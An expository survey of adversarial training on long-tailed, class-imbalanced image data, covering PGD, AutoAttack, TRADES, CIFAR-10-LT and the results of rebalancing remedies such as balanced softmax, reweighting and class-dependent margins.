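# Adversarial training on long-tailed and class-imbalanced data

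## Adversarial training, long-tailed data and the standard remedies for rare classes

Adversarial training is a method for making classifiers resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. An attack alters each training image to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered images. In long-tailed data, a few classes supply most of the examples and many classes have only a few each. Nearly all the early work on adversarial training used datasets with classes of equal size, above all CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Data gathered outside the laboratory is seldom so balanced. When researchers ran adversarial training on imbalanced data, the rare classes had little resistance to attack, and sometimes almost none.

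Systematic work on adversarial training with long-tailed data began in 2021. It draws on two older lines of research, one on adversarial attacks and defences and the other on rare classes, and many of its methods combine techniques that existed by 2020.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's prediction. Other networks often misclassify the same altered image, even if they were trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the standard example, a panda that a network labels correctly until someone adds a faint pattern to the picture.

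*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's output. A linear model scores an image by multiplying each of its n input values by a weight and adding the results. If every input moves by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs.

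This argument led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs little computation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the error. It then keeps only the signs and shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images that Goodfellow and colleagues altered in this way. A network of the same kind trained on a mixture of clean and altered images misclassified 17.9% of images altered by this method.

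Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into the formulation that nearly everyone has used since:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the perturbation and L the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change to each image that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss on the changed images. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change and is usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. The E stands for an average over the training data, so a class with a third of the images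 accounts for a third of the terms.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the one-step attack with smaller steps:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) )

Starting from a random point near the original image, PGD takes a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget, and these two steps repeat. To check whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations, researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD finds perturbations about as harmful as any gradient-based method can find, but the evidence does not extend to other kinds of attack.

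They trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven PGD steps of size 2, with a budget of 8. It reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, while the same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy even with equal classes. They also found that a network too small for the task predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD, although it was accurate with ordinary training. This is relevant to rare classes because the easiest way to lower the worst-case loss was to abandon all the classes but one.

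### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack, and it depends on the attack used. A stronger attack may succeed on images where a weaker one failed, so every published figure is an upper bound on the true value.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how loose the bound can be with PGD. Part of the trouble is the fixed step size. The rest comes from cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the image is

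∇_x L = (p_y − 1) ∇_x z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇_x z_i

where z_i is the logit of class i (the raw score before conversion to probabilities) and p_i the resulting probability. If the network is extremely confident, p_y is close to 1, all the other p_i are close to 0, and the whole gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces exactly this state without changing a single decision. On one CIFAR-10 defence, a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. The real figure was no higher than 40.22%.

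Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. The first is an improved PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls. The second is the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, whose basic form is

DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

with z_π1 and z_π3 the largest and third-largest logits. A constant factor in the logits cancels between numerator and denominator, so rescaling cannot hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients at all.

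Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on 49 deterministic defences. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. Plain adversarial training did fairly well, with the model from Mądry and colleagues falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack soon became the standard test. The RobustBench leaderboard, which *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used as its testbed, lists AutoAttack accuracy for more than 120 defence models. Several remedies for rare classes change the logits, so PGD's sensitivity to logit scale matters a good deal when people combine these remedies with adversarial training.

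### The TRADES loss

The other common form of adversarial training separates being right from being stable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a perturbation of size at most ε can push across the decision boundary.

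Reducing natural error can increase robust error. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates between two classes every ε units. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is close enough to a boundary for an attack to succeed. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, and both of its errors are 50%. The constant classifier is therefore more robust, much as it was for Mądry's small network.

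Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error. In the form with Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) state it in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, it is

E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max_x′ KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) ) ]

where x′ ranges over the permitted perturbations of x. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities on the perturbed image depart from those on the clean one, and it is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β (which the original paper writes as 1/λ) sets the balance. With a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and cut clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. A larger network with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.43% robust accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack, which AutoAttack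 later reduced to 53.08%.

The second term contains no labels. A network can keep it small by giving a wrong answer consistently, for example by calling a truck a car both before and after the attack. Only the first term penalises that mistake, and trucks may contribute very little to that term if they are a rare class in long-tailed data.

### How researchers build a long-tailed benchmark

Some datasets are naturally long-tailed. The 2018 version of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, has 437,513 training images of 8,142 species, and the species with the most images has 500 times as many as the species with the fewest. In *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024) distinguish long-tailed data from ordinary class imbalance by the large number of small classes, which together matter a great deal. They note that people now use the two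 terms interchangeably.

Adversarial training costs many times more than ordinary training, so most experiments use small artificial versions instead. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, made theirs by deleting training images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 so that class sizes shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next. With C classes numbered from 0 and an imbalance ratio K (the largest class divided by the smallest), the size of class i is

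n_i = n_max · K^(−i/(C−1))

For CIFAR-10 with K = 50, each class has 50^(−1/9), or about 0.65, times as many images as the one before. If the sizes follow the dataset's own numbering, the result is:

| Class | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Car | 3,237 | 1,000 |
| Bird | 2,096 | 1,000 |
| Cat | 1,357 | 1,000 |
| Deer | 879 | 1,000 |
| Dog | 569 | 1,000 |
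| Frog | 368 | 1,000 |
| Horse | 239 | 1,000 |
| Ship | 154 | 1,000 |
| Truck | 100 | 1,000 |

CIFAR-10-LT has unequal classes and keeps about 14,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a 72% reduction. A drop in robust accuracy relative to full CIFAR-10 could come from either the imbalance or the smaller amount of data.

The test set normally stays balanced. If it had the same proportions as the training set, horses, ships and trucks together would make up 3.5% of it, and a classifier that never recognised any of them could still score 96.5%. On the balanced test set, the same classifier can score at most 70%. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, give practical reasons for caring about the balanced figure, including fairness and the chance that a model will move to a setting where the rare classes are less rare. However,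 the class proportions then differ between training and testing, so answering "aeroplane" every time is right for 36% of the training images but only 10% of the test images.

The mismatch greatly increases error in ordinary training, even without an attacker. Cui and colleagues measured an error of 6.61% for a 32-layer network on full CIFAR-10, 25.19% at an imbalance ratio of 50 and 29.64% at a ratio of 100. These averages don't show how the errors are distributed across classes. Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from a set of film reviews and trained a network to tell positive from negative. It misclassified 2.86% of the positive reviews and 70.78% of the negative ones.

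### Resampling, reweighting, margins and retraining

The oldest remedy is resampling. Oversampling repeats examples of rare classes, and undersampling discards examples of common ones. Undersampling every class of CIFAR-10-LT to the size of the smallest would keep only 1,000 of 14,000 images. Oversampling would show the network the same 100 truck images fifty times for each pass through the aeroplane images, and a large network can memorise them.

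Reweighting leaves the data alone and multiplies the loss of each example by a factor that is larger for rarer classes. The obvious factor is 1/n_y, but on strongly imbalanced data it tends to make training unstable and to harm the common classes. Cui and colleagues argued that it also overstates the difference between classes, because images of the same thing overlap in content and the five-thousandth aeroplane adds less than the fiftieth. They modelled a class as a region of volume N, with each image covering one unit of it. If the first n − 1 images already cover an expected volume E_(n−1), the next one falls inside that volume with probability E_(n−1)/N and otherwise adds one unit, so

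E_n = 1 + β E_(n−1), with β = (N − 1)/N

which solves to E_n = (1 − β^n)/(1 − β). They call this the effective number of samples, and weight each class by its inverse. (This β has nothing to do with the one in TRADES.) The choice of β matters a lot. For 5,000 aeroplanes and 100 trucks, β = 0.9999 gives effective numbers of about 3,935 and 99.5, so a truck counts roughly 40 times as much as an aeroplane. With β = 0.999 it counts about 10 times as much, and with β = 0.99 only 1.6 times. At a ratio of 50, the best setting cut the error on CIFAR-10-LT from 25.19% to 20.73%, and on the 100-class version from 56.15% to 54.68%.

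Cao and colleagues also raise a theoretical doubt about reweighting, which they take from earlier work. If a model can separate the training classes perfectly and nothing limits the size of its parameters, logistic regression ends up with the same widest-margin boundary however the examples are weighted. Large networks can usually fit their training data perfectly.

Cao and colleagues therefore worked on the margin itself, meaning the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest of the others. They started from a bound on test error. For class j it grows with 1/(γ_j √n_j), where γ_j is the smallest margin of any training example in the class, so a class with few examples needs a wider margin for the same guarantee. With two classes, shifting the boundary towards one takes from its margin exactly what it gives to the other, and the sum γ_1 + γ_2 stays fixed. Minimising

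1/(γ_1 √n_1) + 1/(γ_2 √n_2)

under that condition requires γ_1² √n_1 = γ_2² √n_2, which means that the best margin is proportional to n^(−1/4). A class of 100 should have a margin about 2.7 times as wide as a class of 5,000. They had no such derivation for more than two classes and carried the rule over. Their loss, LDAM, subtracts Δ_y = c/n_y^(1/4) from the logit of the correct class during training, with a tunable constant c, so that the network has to win by that much before the loss becomes small.

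They combined the margin with a change of timing. Reweighting and resampling from the start produced worse internal features (the representation of the image that the network's last layer works from) than plain training did. So they trained with equal weights until the last reduction of the learning rate, and only then began to reweight. Their errors at an imbalance ratio of 100 were:

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT error | CIFAR-100-LT error |
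|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.64% | 61.68% |
| Effective-number resampling | 29.45% | 66.56% |
| Effective-number reweighting | 27.63% | 66.01% |
| Equal margins, deferred reweighting | 24.94% | 59.49% |
| Class-dependent margins, deferred reweighting | 22.97% | 57.96% |

The table slightly understates how well reweighting performs. Its 66.01% error is the same figure that Cui and colleagues list for β = 0.9999, a setting they found unsuitable for CIFAR-100. When they chose the loss and β by cross-validation, the error was 60.40%. Deferral still seems to account for the larger part of the gain. Equal margins with deferred reweighting did better than reweighting from the start, and making the margins depend on class size improved results by about two more points on CIFAR-10-LT and one and a half on CIFAR-100-LT.

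If plain training gives the better features, rebalancing can be left out of feature learning altogether. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-stage method that does this. It trains the whole network on the original data, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer with resampled or reweighted data. Rebalancing the 100 trucks then affects only the position of the final boundaries, and the network has less opportunity to memorise them.

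### Balanced softmax and logit adjustment

The remaining remedy changes the logits. *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2020) describes the main difficulty of long-tailed recognition as the mismatch between imbalanced training labels and a balanced test set. Bayes' rule gives the size of the logit correction for this mismatch.

Write p(x | y) for the probability of image x among images of class y, and π_y = n_y/N for the class's share of the N training images. In the training data, the probability that image x belongs to class y is

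p_train(y | x) = π_y p(x | y) / Σ_j π_j p(x | j)

In a balanced test set all the shares are equal and cancel:

p_test(y | x) = p(x | y) / Σ_j p(x | j)

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, e^(z_y) / Σ_j e^(z_j). For these to equal p_test, e^(z_y) has to be proportional to p(x | y), with the same factor for every class. Substituting that into the first formula gives

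p_train(y | x) = n_y e^(z_y) / Σ_j n_j e^(z_j)

since N cancels as well. The training images come from the training distribution, so this is the expression to fit to them, and the balanced softmax loss is minus its logarithm:

L = −log( n_y e^(z_y) / Σ_j n_j e^(z_j) )

Because n_j e^(z_j) = e^(z_j + log n_j), the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with log n_j added to the logit of each class j. Using the logits z without these offsets at test time gives predictions suited to balanced classes.

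If the truck class has 100 training images and the aeroplane class has 5,000, their offsets differ by log 5,000 − log 100 = log 50, or about 3.9. When the network gives an image equal logits for the two classes, the truck's probability in the loss is 1 in 51. To raise it to one half, the network has to make the truck's logit 3.9 higher than the aeroplane's. The network therefore learns to score trucks higher than it would under plain cross-entropy, and this advantage remains after the offsets are removed.

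The other form of logit adjustment applies the correction after training. A network trained with plain cross-entropy learns logits that already contain log n_j, so this form subtracts log n_j before making a prediction. Suppose such a network gives a picture a logit of 2 for truck and 5 for aeroplane. Uncorrected, the odds are 20 to 1 for aeroplane. Subtracting log 100 for truck and log 5,000 for aeroplane leaves −2.6 and −3.5, and the odds become 2.5 to 1 for truck. In Wu and colleagues' account of both forms, a factor τ multiplies the logarithm. The derivation gives τ = 1, and other values are chosen by tuning.

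The derivation assumes that p(x | y) is the same in training and at test, so trucks look the same in both and only their number differs. It also assumes that the network fits the training distribution well. This second assumption is doubtful with only 100 trucks, and the offset doesn't help, because it removes the bias towards common classes but adds no information about what trucks look like. Adversarial training also makes the first assumption less plausible, because the attack computes each perturbation from the current network, so the distribution of perturbed trucks shifts as the network changes.

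### Unequal robustness with equal classes

A class can be weak because it is rare, because it is easy to confuse with other classes, or both. On full CIFAR-10, where every class has 5,000 training images, adversarially trained networks are still much more robust on some classes than others. The usual example is the cat class, whose robust accuracy is typically well below the average. Cats look like dogs and several of the other animals, so many cat images lie close to a decision boundary, which is what boundary error measures.

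In CIFAR-10-LT, the rarest classes are not always the hardest to recognise. When class sizes decrease in the order of the dataset's numbering, cats are the fourth-largest class, with 1,357 images at an imbalance ratio of 50, while the relatively easy ships and trucks are the smallest classes. A low score for trucks therefore probably understates how much rarity would hurt a harder class, and a low score for cats is due in large part to how hard cats are to recognise. Comparing each class's score with its score after training on balanced data helps separate the effects of rarity and difficulty, and Wu and colleagues trained on both versions of CIFAR-10 for that purpose.

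## The first tests of standard remedies inside adversarial training (2021)

Wu and colleagues trained networks on full CIFAR-10 and on the long-tailed version, with and without adversarial training, and compared them class by class. On the full dataset, the adversarially trained network had similar clean accuracy on all ten classes, but it was much less robust on birds, cats and deer than on the rest. On the long-tailed data, both clean and robust accuracy fell from the common classes to the rare ones, and the fall in clean accuracy was steeper with adversarial training than without it. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and here it did so most on the rare classes.

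At an imbalance ratio of 50, their ordinary network had 77.16% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under PGD. Plain adversarial training gave 62.33% clean accuracy and 29.30% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy therefore fell by about 15 points, compared with 8 points for Mądry and colleagues on full CIFAR-10, although the two experiments used different training settings.

### Clean accuracy minus boundary error

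To separate the two ways in which a class can fail, Wu and colleagues used the identity behind TRADES. Zhang and colleagues had split robust error into natural error and boundary error. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

robust accuracy = clean accuracy − boundary error

Boundary error counts the correct answers that a permitted perturbation can overturn. No one can measure it exactly for a deep network, so Wu and colleagues estimated it as clean accuracy minus accuracy under AutoAttack. This estimate is slightly off when an attack turns a wrong answer into a right one, but they found that this rarely happens. It can also be too low because AutoAttack may miss perturbations that would have worked.

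The identity shows how a remedy can raise clean accuracy but barely improve robustness. Suppose a remedy corrects the model's predictions on 100 of 1,000 test images and changes nothing else. Clean accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. If an attack can undo 90 of those corrections, boundary error rises by 9 points and robust accuracy rises by only 1.

### The table of remedies

Wu and colleagues combined adversarial training with most of the existing remedies for ordinary long-tailed training. They used CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50 and WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer network with ten times the usual number of channels. They trained for 80 epochs (passes through the data), using a five-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. They tested the network from the last epoch, so their figures include any robust overfitting, the fall in test robustness that often occurs late in adversarial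 training. They tested it with a 20-step PGD attack and the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, leaving out the other two because they fooled the network on very few additional images.

Some of the remedies in their table are resampling, reweighting, class-dependent margins and the class-size bias, which is the log n_i offset of balanced softmax. The others work as follows:

- A class-dependent temperature multiplies each logit during training by (n_i/n_max)^0.3. This is 1 for aeroplanes and about 0.31 for trucks, so the network has to learn larger raw scores for trucks.
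- The focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p_y)², which gives little weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. The reweighting rows combine this loss with the effective-number weights.
- A cosine classifier scores a class by the angle between the image's features and the class's weight vector, and ignores the length of both.
- A learnable scale is a single multiplier for each class, which the network learns after all its other weights have been frozen.
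- Classifier rescaling divides each class's weight vector by n_i^0.3 after training. Classifier normalisation divides it by the square of its own length.
- Feature disentangling subtracts part of each image's features along one direction that all images share.

The results, in per cent, were:

| Stage | Remedy | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None (plain adversarial training) | 62.33 | 29.30 | 28.15 | 34.18 |
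| Training | Cosine classifier | 56.59 | 29.38 | 27.23 | 29.36 |
| Training | Class-dependent margin | 63.24 | 29.81 | 28.70 | 34.54 |
| Training | Cosine classifier with equal margins | 58.47 | 31.73 | 28.45 | 30.02 |
| Training | Class-dependent temperature | 73.11 | 30.12 | 28.62 | 44.49 |
| Training | Class-size bias | 74.46 | 32.45 | 30.55 | 43.91 |
| Training | Focal loss | 62.07 | 30.73 | 28.12 | 33.95 |
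| Training | Resampling | 58.62 | 25.06 | 24.25 | 34.37 |
| Training | Reweighting | 64.33 | 34.53 | 29.01 | 35.32 |
| Fine-tuning | Last layer, one epoch of resampling | 70.88 | 29.81 | 28.59 | 42.29 |
| Fine-tuning | Last layer, one epoch of reweighting | 71.72 | 32.34 | 28.25 | 43.47 |
| Fine-tuning | Learnable scale | 69.63 | 28.81 | 27.99 | 41.64 |
| After training | Classifier rescaling | 73.84 | 39.05 | 28.23 | 45.61 |
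| After training | Classifier normalisation | 72.70 | 36.57 | 29.77 | 42.93 |
| After training | Class-size bias | 74.25 | 31.95 | 30.45 | 43.80 |
| After training | Feature disentangling | 71.16 | 32.69 | 30.48 | 40.68 |

Nine of the fifteen remedies raised clean accuracy by at least 7 points, and some needed almost no computation. Retraining the last layer for one epoch raised clean accuracy above 70%, and further epochs made little difference.

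Robust accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changed. The class-size bias did best, raising clean accuracy by 12.1 points and robust accuracy by 2.4, so boundary error rose by 9.7 points. The class-dependent temperature raised clean and robust accuracy by 10.8 and 0.5 points, and classifier rescaling raised them by 11.5 and 0.1.

Wu and colleagues got nearly the same result whether they applied the class-size bias during training or subtracted it from the logits of a plain adversarially trained network. Most of its benefit therefore came from moving the decision boundaries, not from learning better features. This probably also explains why so little of the gain was robust. For example, moving the boundary between trucks and aeroplanes towards the aeroplanes corrects truck images that were just on the wrong side, but leaves them so close to the boundary that a small perturbation can push them back.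 It also brings some aeroplane images within an attack's reach.

Resampling throughout training harmed robust accuracy the most, lowering it by 3.9 points, and lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. Applying the same resampling only when training the last layer gave 70.88% clean accuracy and 28.59% robust accuracy. The damage therefore seems to come from resampling while the network learns its features, which fits the concern that a large network memorises the few truck images when it sees them repeatedly.

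The plain cosine classifier had the lowest boundary error, which Wu and colleagues took as a reason to build their own method, RoBal, on a cosine classifier. Part of the reduction comes from its lower clean accuracy, because a network that classifies fewer clean images correctly has fewer that an attack can turn into errors. Of the clean images that each network classified correctly, 48% were still classified correctly under AutoAttack with the cosine classifier, 45% with plain adversarial training and 41% with the class-size bias. The cosine classifier's advantage by this measure is small, and its overall robust accuracy was lower than that of plain adversarial training.

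### Why rescaled logits make PGD look weaker

Classifier rescaling reached 39.05% robust accuracy under PGD, far more than any other remedy in the table. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 28.23%, about the same as with no remedy. Wu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the size of the logits.

Multiplying every logit of a trained network by a positive constant c changes no prediction, so true robust accuracy stays the same. But the cross-entropy loss becomes

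L_c = −c z_y + log Σ_j e^(c z_j)

and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇L_c = c ( −∇z_y + Σ_j p_j ∇z_j ), with p_j = e^(c z_j) / Σ_k e^(c z_k)

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to

∇L_c = c Σ_(i≠y) p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Each term in the sum points in a direction that raises one wrong class relative to the correct one, and p_i determines how much that direction counts. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the c in front makes no difference in exact arithmetic. The c inside the probabilities does, since the ratio of two weights is

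p_i / p_k = e^(c (z_i − z_k))

Take a truck image with logits of 4 for truck, 2 for car and 1 for aeroplane, and ignore the other classes. The probabilities at three scales are:

| Scale c | Truck | Car | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.339 | 0.332 | 0.329 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 1 | about 10^−87 | about 10^−130 |

At the original scale, the direction towards "car" has nearly three times the weight of the direction towards "aeroplane". This helps the attack because making the model misclassify the image as a car is easier than making it misclassify the image as an aeroplane.

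At c = 100, both wrong-class probabilities fall below about 10^−45, the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so the computer stores them as zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD stays at its random starting point. Croce and Hein had already found this failure on balanced data.

At c = 0.01, the problem is averaging. All the probabilities approach 1/C, where C is the number of classes. If W_i is the weight vector of class i in the last layer, the gradient with respect to the image's features has the direction

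(1/C) Σ_i W_i − W_y

This direction points from the correct class's weight vector to the average of all the weight vectors. It is the same for every truck image and at every step of the attack, whichever wrong class is closest. This weakens the attack but does not stop it from working, because the gradient still passes back through the earlier layers, which respond differently to different images. Wu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the effect when they conclude that the repeated attack degenerates into a single step.

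They confirmed both effects by dividing the last layer's weights by 10^κ, with κ running from −4 to 3. Clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy stayed flat. PGD accuracy was lowest near κ = 0, where the weights are unchanged, and rose on both sides. With shrunken logits, it levelled off, as expected from an attack that is weaker but still works. With enlarged logits, the share of zero gradients rose until it roughly equalled clean accuracy. Croce and Hein had seen this share approach 100% because they included only correctly classified images. A misclassified image keeps a usable gradient, since one of the wrong classes has a probability near 1.

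Classifier rescaling divides each class's weights by n_i^0.3, where n_i is the class size. This reduces aeroplane logits by a factor of about 13 and truck logits by a factor of about 4. The difference between the two factors is the intended correction, but shrinking every logit by at least a factor of 4 also weakens PGD. Reweighting had a gap of 5.5 points between PGD and AutoAttack, compared with 1.2 for plain adversarial training, even though its weights were not rescaled. The focal loss may explain this, because larger logits do little to reduce it once the network is fairly confident.

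Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the numerical errors in more detail in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They rearranged the gradient so that its most important term, which closes the gap Δ between the two highest logits, has the coefficient c(1 − p_max), where p_max is the highest probability. Rounding errors have a limited absolute size, so they do the most damage when this coefficient is small, which happens when c is either tiny or so large that p_max is almost 1. The best scale lies in between, and with only two classes the coefficient is largest when cΔ is about 1.28. Their attack rescales each image's logits accordingly. Rounding explains the vanishing gradients well, but it is unlikely to explain the classifier-rescaling result, because a reduction of 4 to 13 times leaves the numbers far above the limits of 32-bit arithmetic.

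RoBal had the same weakness. Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, multiplied its logits by 10 while generating attacks and left the classifier unchanged. On an 18-layer network, RoBal's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 38.46% to 33.54%, and it was 31.14% under AutoAttack. The stronger attack suggests that the cosine classifier's logits were too small and PGD was averaging directions. Li and colleagues call the problem gradient vanishing, but larger logits would make saturated probabilities worse.

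This mistake is still easy to make. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025), a network trained with its logits divided by 100 in the loss, and with no adversarial training, reached 94.29% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The same network trained without the division scored 0%. Dividing the logits during training encourages the network to make them very large, and the attack then used them undivided. Under an attack based on logit differences, the accuracy of the network trained with the division fell to 37.32%. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not resist targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong class.

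### Where a rebalanced loss can enter

Adversarial training uses a loss twice, and the two uses need not share the same formula. Wu and colleagues wrote the procedure as

min_θ E[ L_T(θ, x + δ, y) ], where δ maximises L_A(θ, x + δ, y)

L_A is the loss that the attack maximizes, and L_T is the loss that the weight update minimizes. Both are normally cross-entropy, but a rebalanced loss can replace either or both.

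They tried all three options with four losses. This experiment used batches of 128 images instead of the 64 in the main table, and plain cross-entropy gave 62.29% clean accuracy and 26.78% under AutoAttack. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, from Wu and colleagues' supplement:

| Loss | In the attack | In the weight update | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent margin | 61.27 / 28.23 | 60.70 / 26.75 | 60.79 / 26.97 |
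| Reweighting | 66.77 / 21.07 | 62.76 / 27.77 | 62.78 / 27.94 |
| Class-dependent temperature | 63.98 / 25.96 | 72.93 / 29.45 | 72.70 / 27.21 |
| Class-size bias | 64.09 / 27.31 | 71.33 / 27.82 | 73.00 / 28.28 |

The temperature and bias losses had a larger effect in the weight update, where they raised clean accuracy by 9 to 11 points and robust accuracy by 1 to 3. Used only in the attack, they raised clean accuracy by less than 2 points. Wu and colleagues therefore used the rebalanced loss in the weight update for their main table.

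Reweighting the loss in the attack lowered robust accuracy by 5.7 points. The drop must have come from the focal loss used alongside the weights, because a class weight multiplies an image's whole loss by a positive number and so cannot change the sign of the gradient, which is all that PGD uses. Li and colleagues later tested class weights on ordinary cross-entropy in the attack, while keeping balanced softmax for updating the model. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.05% to 31.50% with their three weighting schemes and 31.15% without weights. The standard errors ran up to 0.67 points, so these results are consistent with no effect.

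The apparent benefit of using margins in the attack is also doubtful. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points over plain cross-entropy under AutoAttack, but by only 0.1 under PGD. That network was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, as was the network trained with the class-size bias in the attack. Every other network in the experiment was at least 0.9 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD.

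In Wu and colleagues' experiments, which method did better depended on the batch size, although they wrote that batch size does not affect the comparison. With batches of 64, the class-size bias scored 30.55% under AutoAttack and the temperature scored 28.62%. With batches of 128, the temperature scored higher, at 29.45% to 27.82%. Increasing the number of attack steps during training from five to seven raised PGD accuracy from 28.14% to 29.70% and lowered clean accuracy from 62.29% to 58.92%. Batch size and attack steps have nothing to do with class size, yet changing them shifted robust accuracy by about as much as most of the robust gains in the main table. The gains in clean accuracy are too large for such settings to explain.

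Later work nevertheless supported the class-size bias. Li and colleagues compared four rebalanced losses in the weight update, using a smaller network and three runs per loss. Balanced softmax reached 66.99% clean accuracy and 31.15% under AutoAttack, while the best of the other three reached 55.26% and 28.26%. They agreed with Wu and colleagues that clean accuracy is easier to improve than robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long Tailed Distributions* (2024) describes balanced softmax as the most critical component of RoBal.

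### Imbalance or too little data

Robust accuracy falls as the imbalance ratio rises. With plain adversarial training, Wu and colleagues measured 35.51% under AutoAttack at a ratio of 10 and 25.97% at a ratio of 100, while clean accuracy fell from 79.45% to 56.72%. Some of this drop may come from having less data, because the training set also shrinks from about 20,400 to about 12,400 images, and adversarial training is known to need a lot of data.

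To separate the two causes, they built a third dataset with as many images as CIFAR-10-LT but with classes of equal size, or about 1,400 images per class at an imbalance ratio of 50. They then compared networks trained on full CIFAR-10, the small balanced set and the long-tailed set.

Training on the small balanced set lowered accuracy fairly uniformly across classes relative to full CIFAR-10. Accuracy declined from common to rare classes only with the long-tailed data, on both clean and attacked images, so having less data overall does not by itself cause that decline.

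The most common classes were even more robust than in the balanced networks. Extra data cannot explain this for aeroplanes, because full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-LT both have 5,000 aeroplane images. Wu and colleagues attributed the gain to the network's bias towards common classes. A network biased towards "aeroplane" places its boundaries further from the aeroplane images, so an attack must change those images more to cause an error. The common classes are therefore robust partly because of the same bias that weakens the rare ones, and a remedy that removes the bias can be expected to make them less robust.

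The cat class is a useful check because it has 1,357 images in the long-tailed set, close to the 1,400 in the small balanced set and far below the 5,000 in the full one. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on cats was higher with the long-tailed data than with full CIFAR-10. Six of the other nine classes were rarer than cats in the long-tailed set, so the bias now favoured cats.

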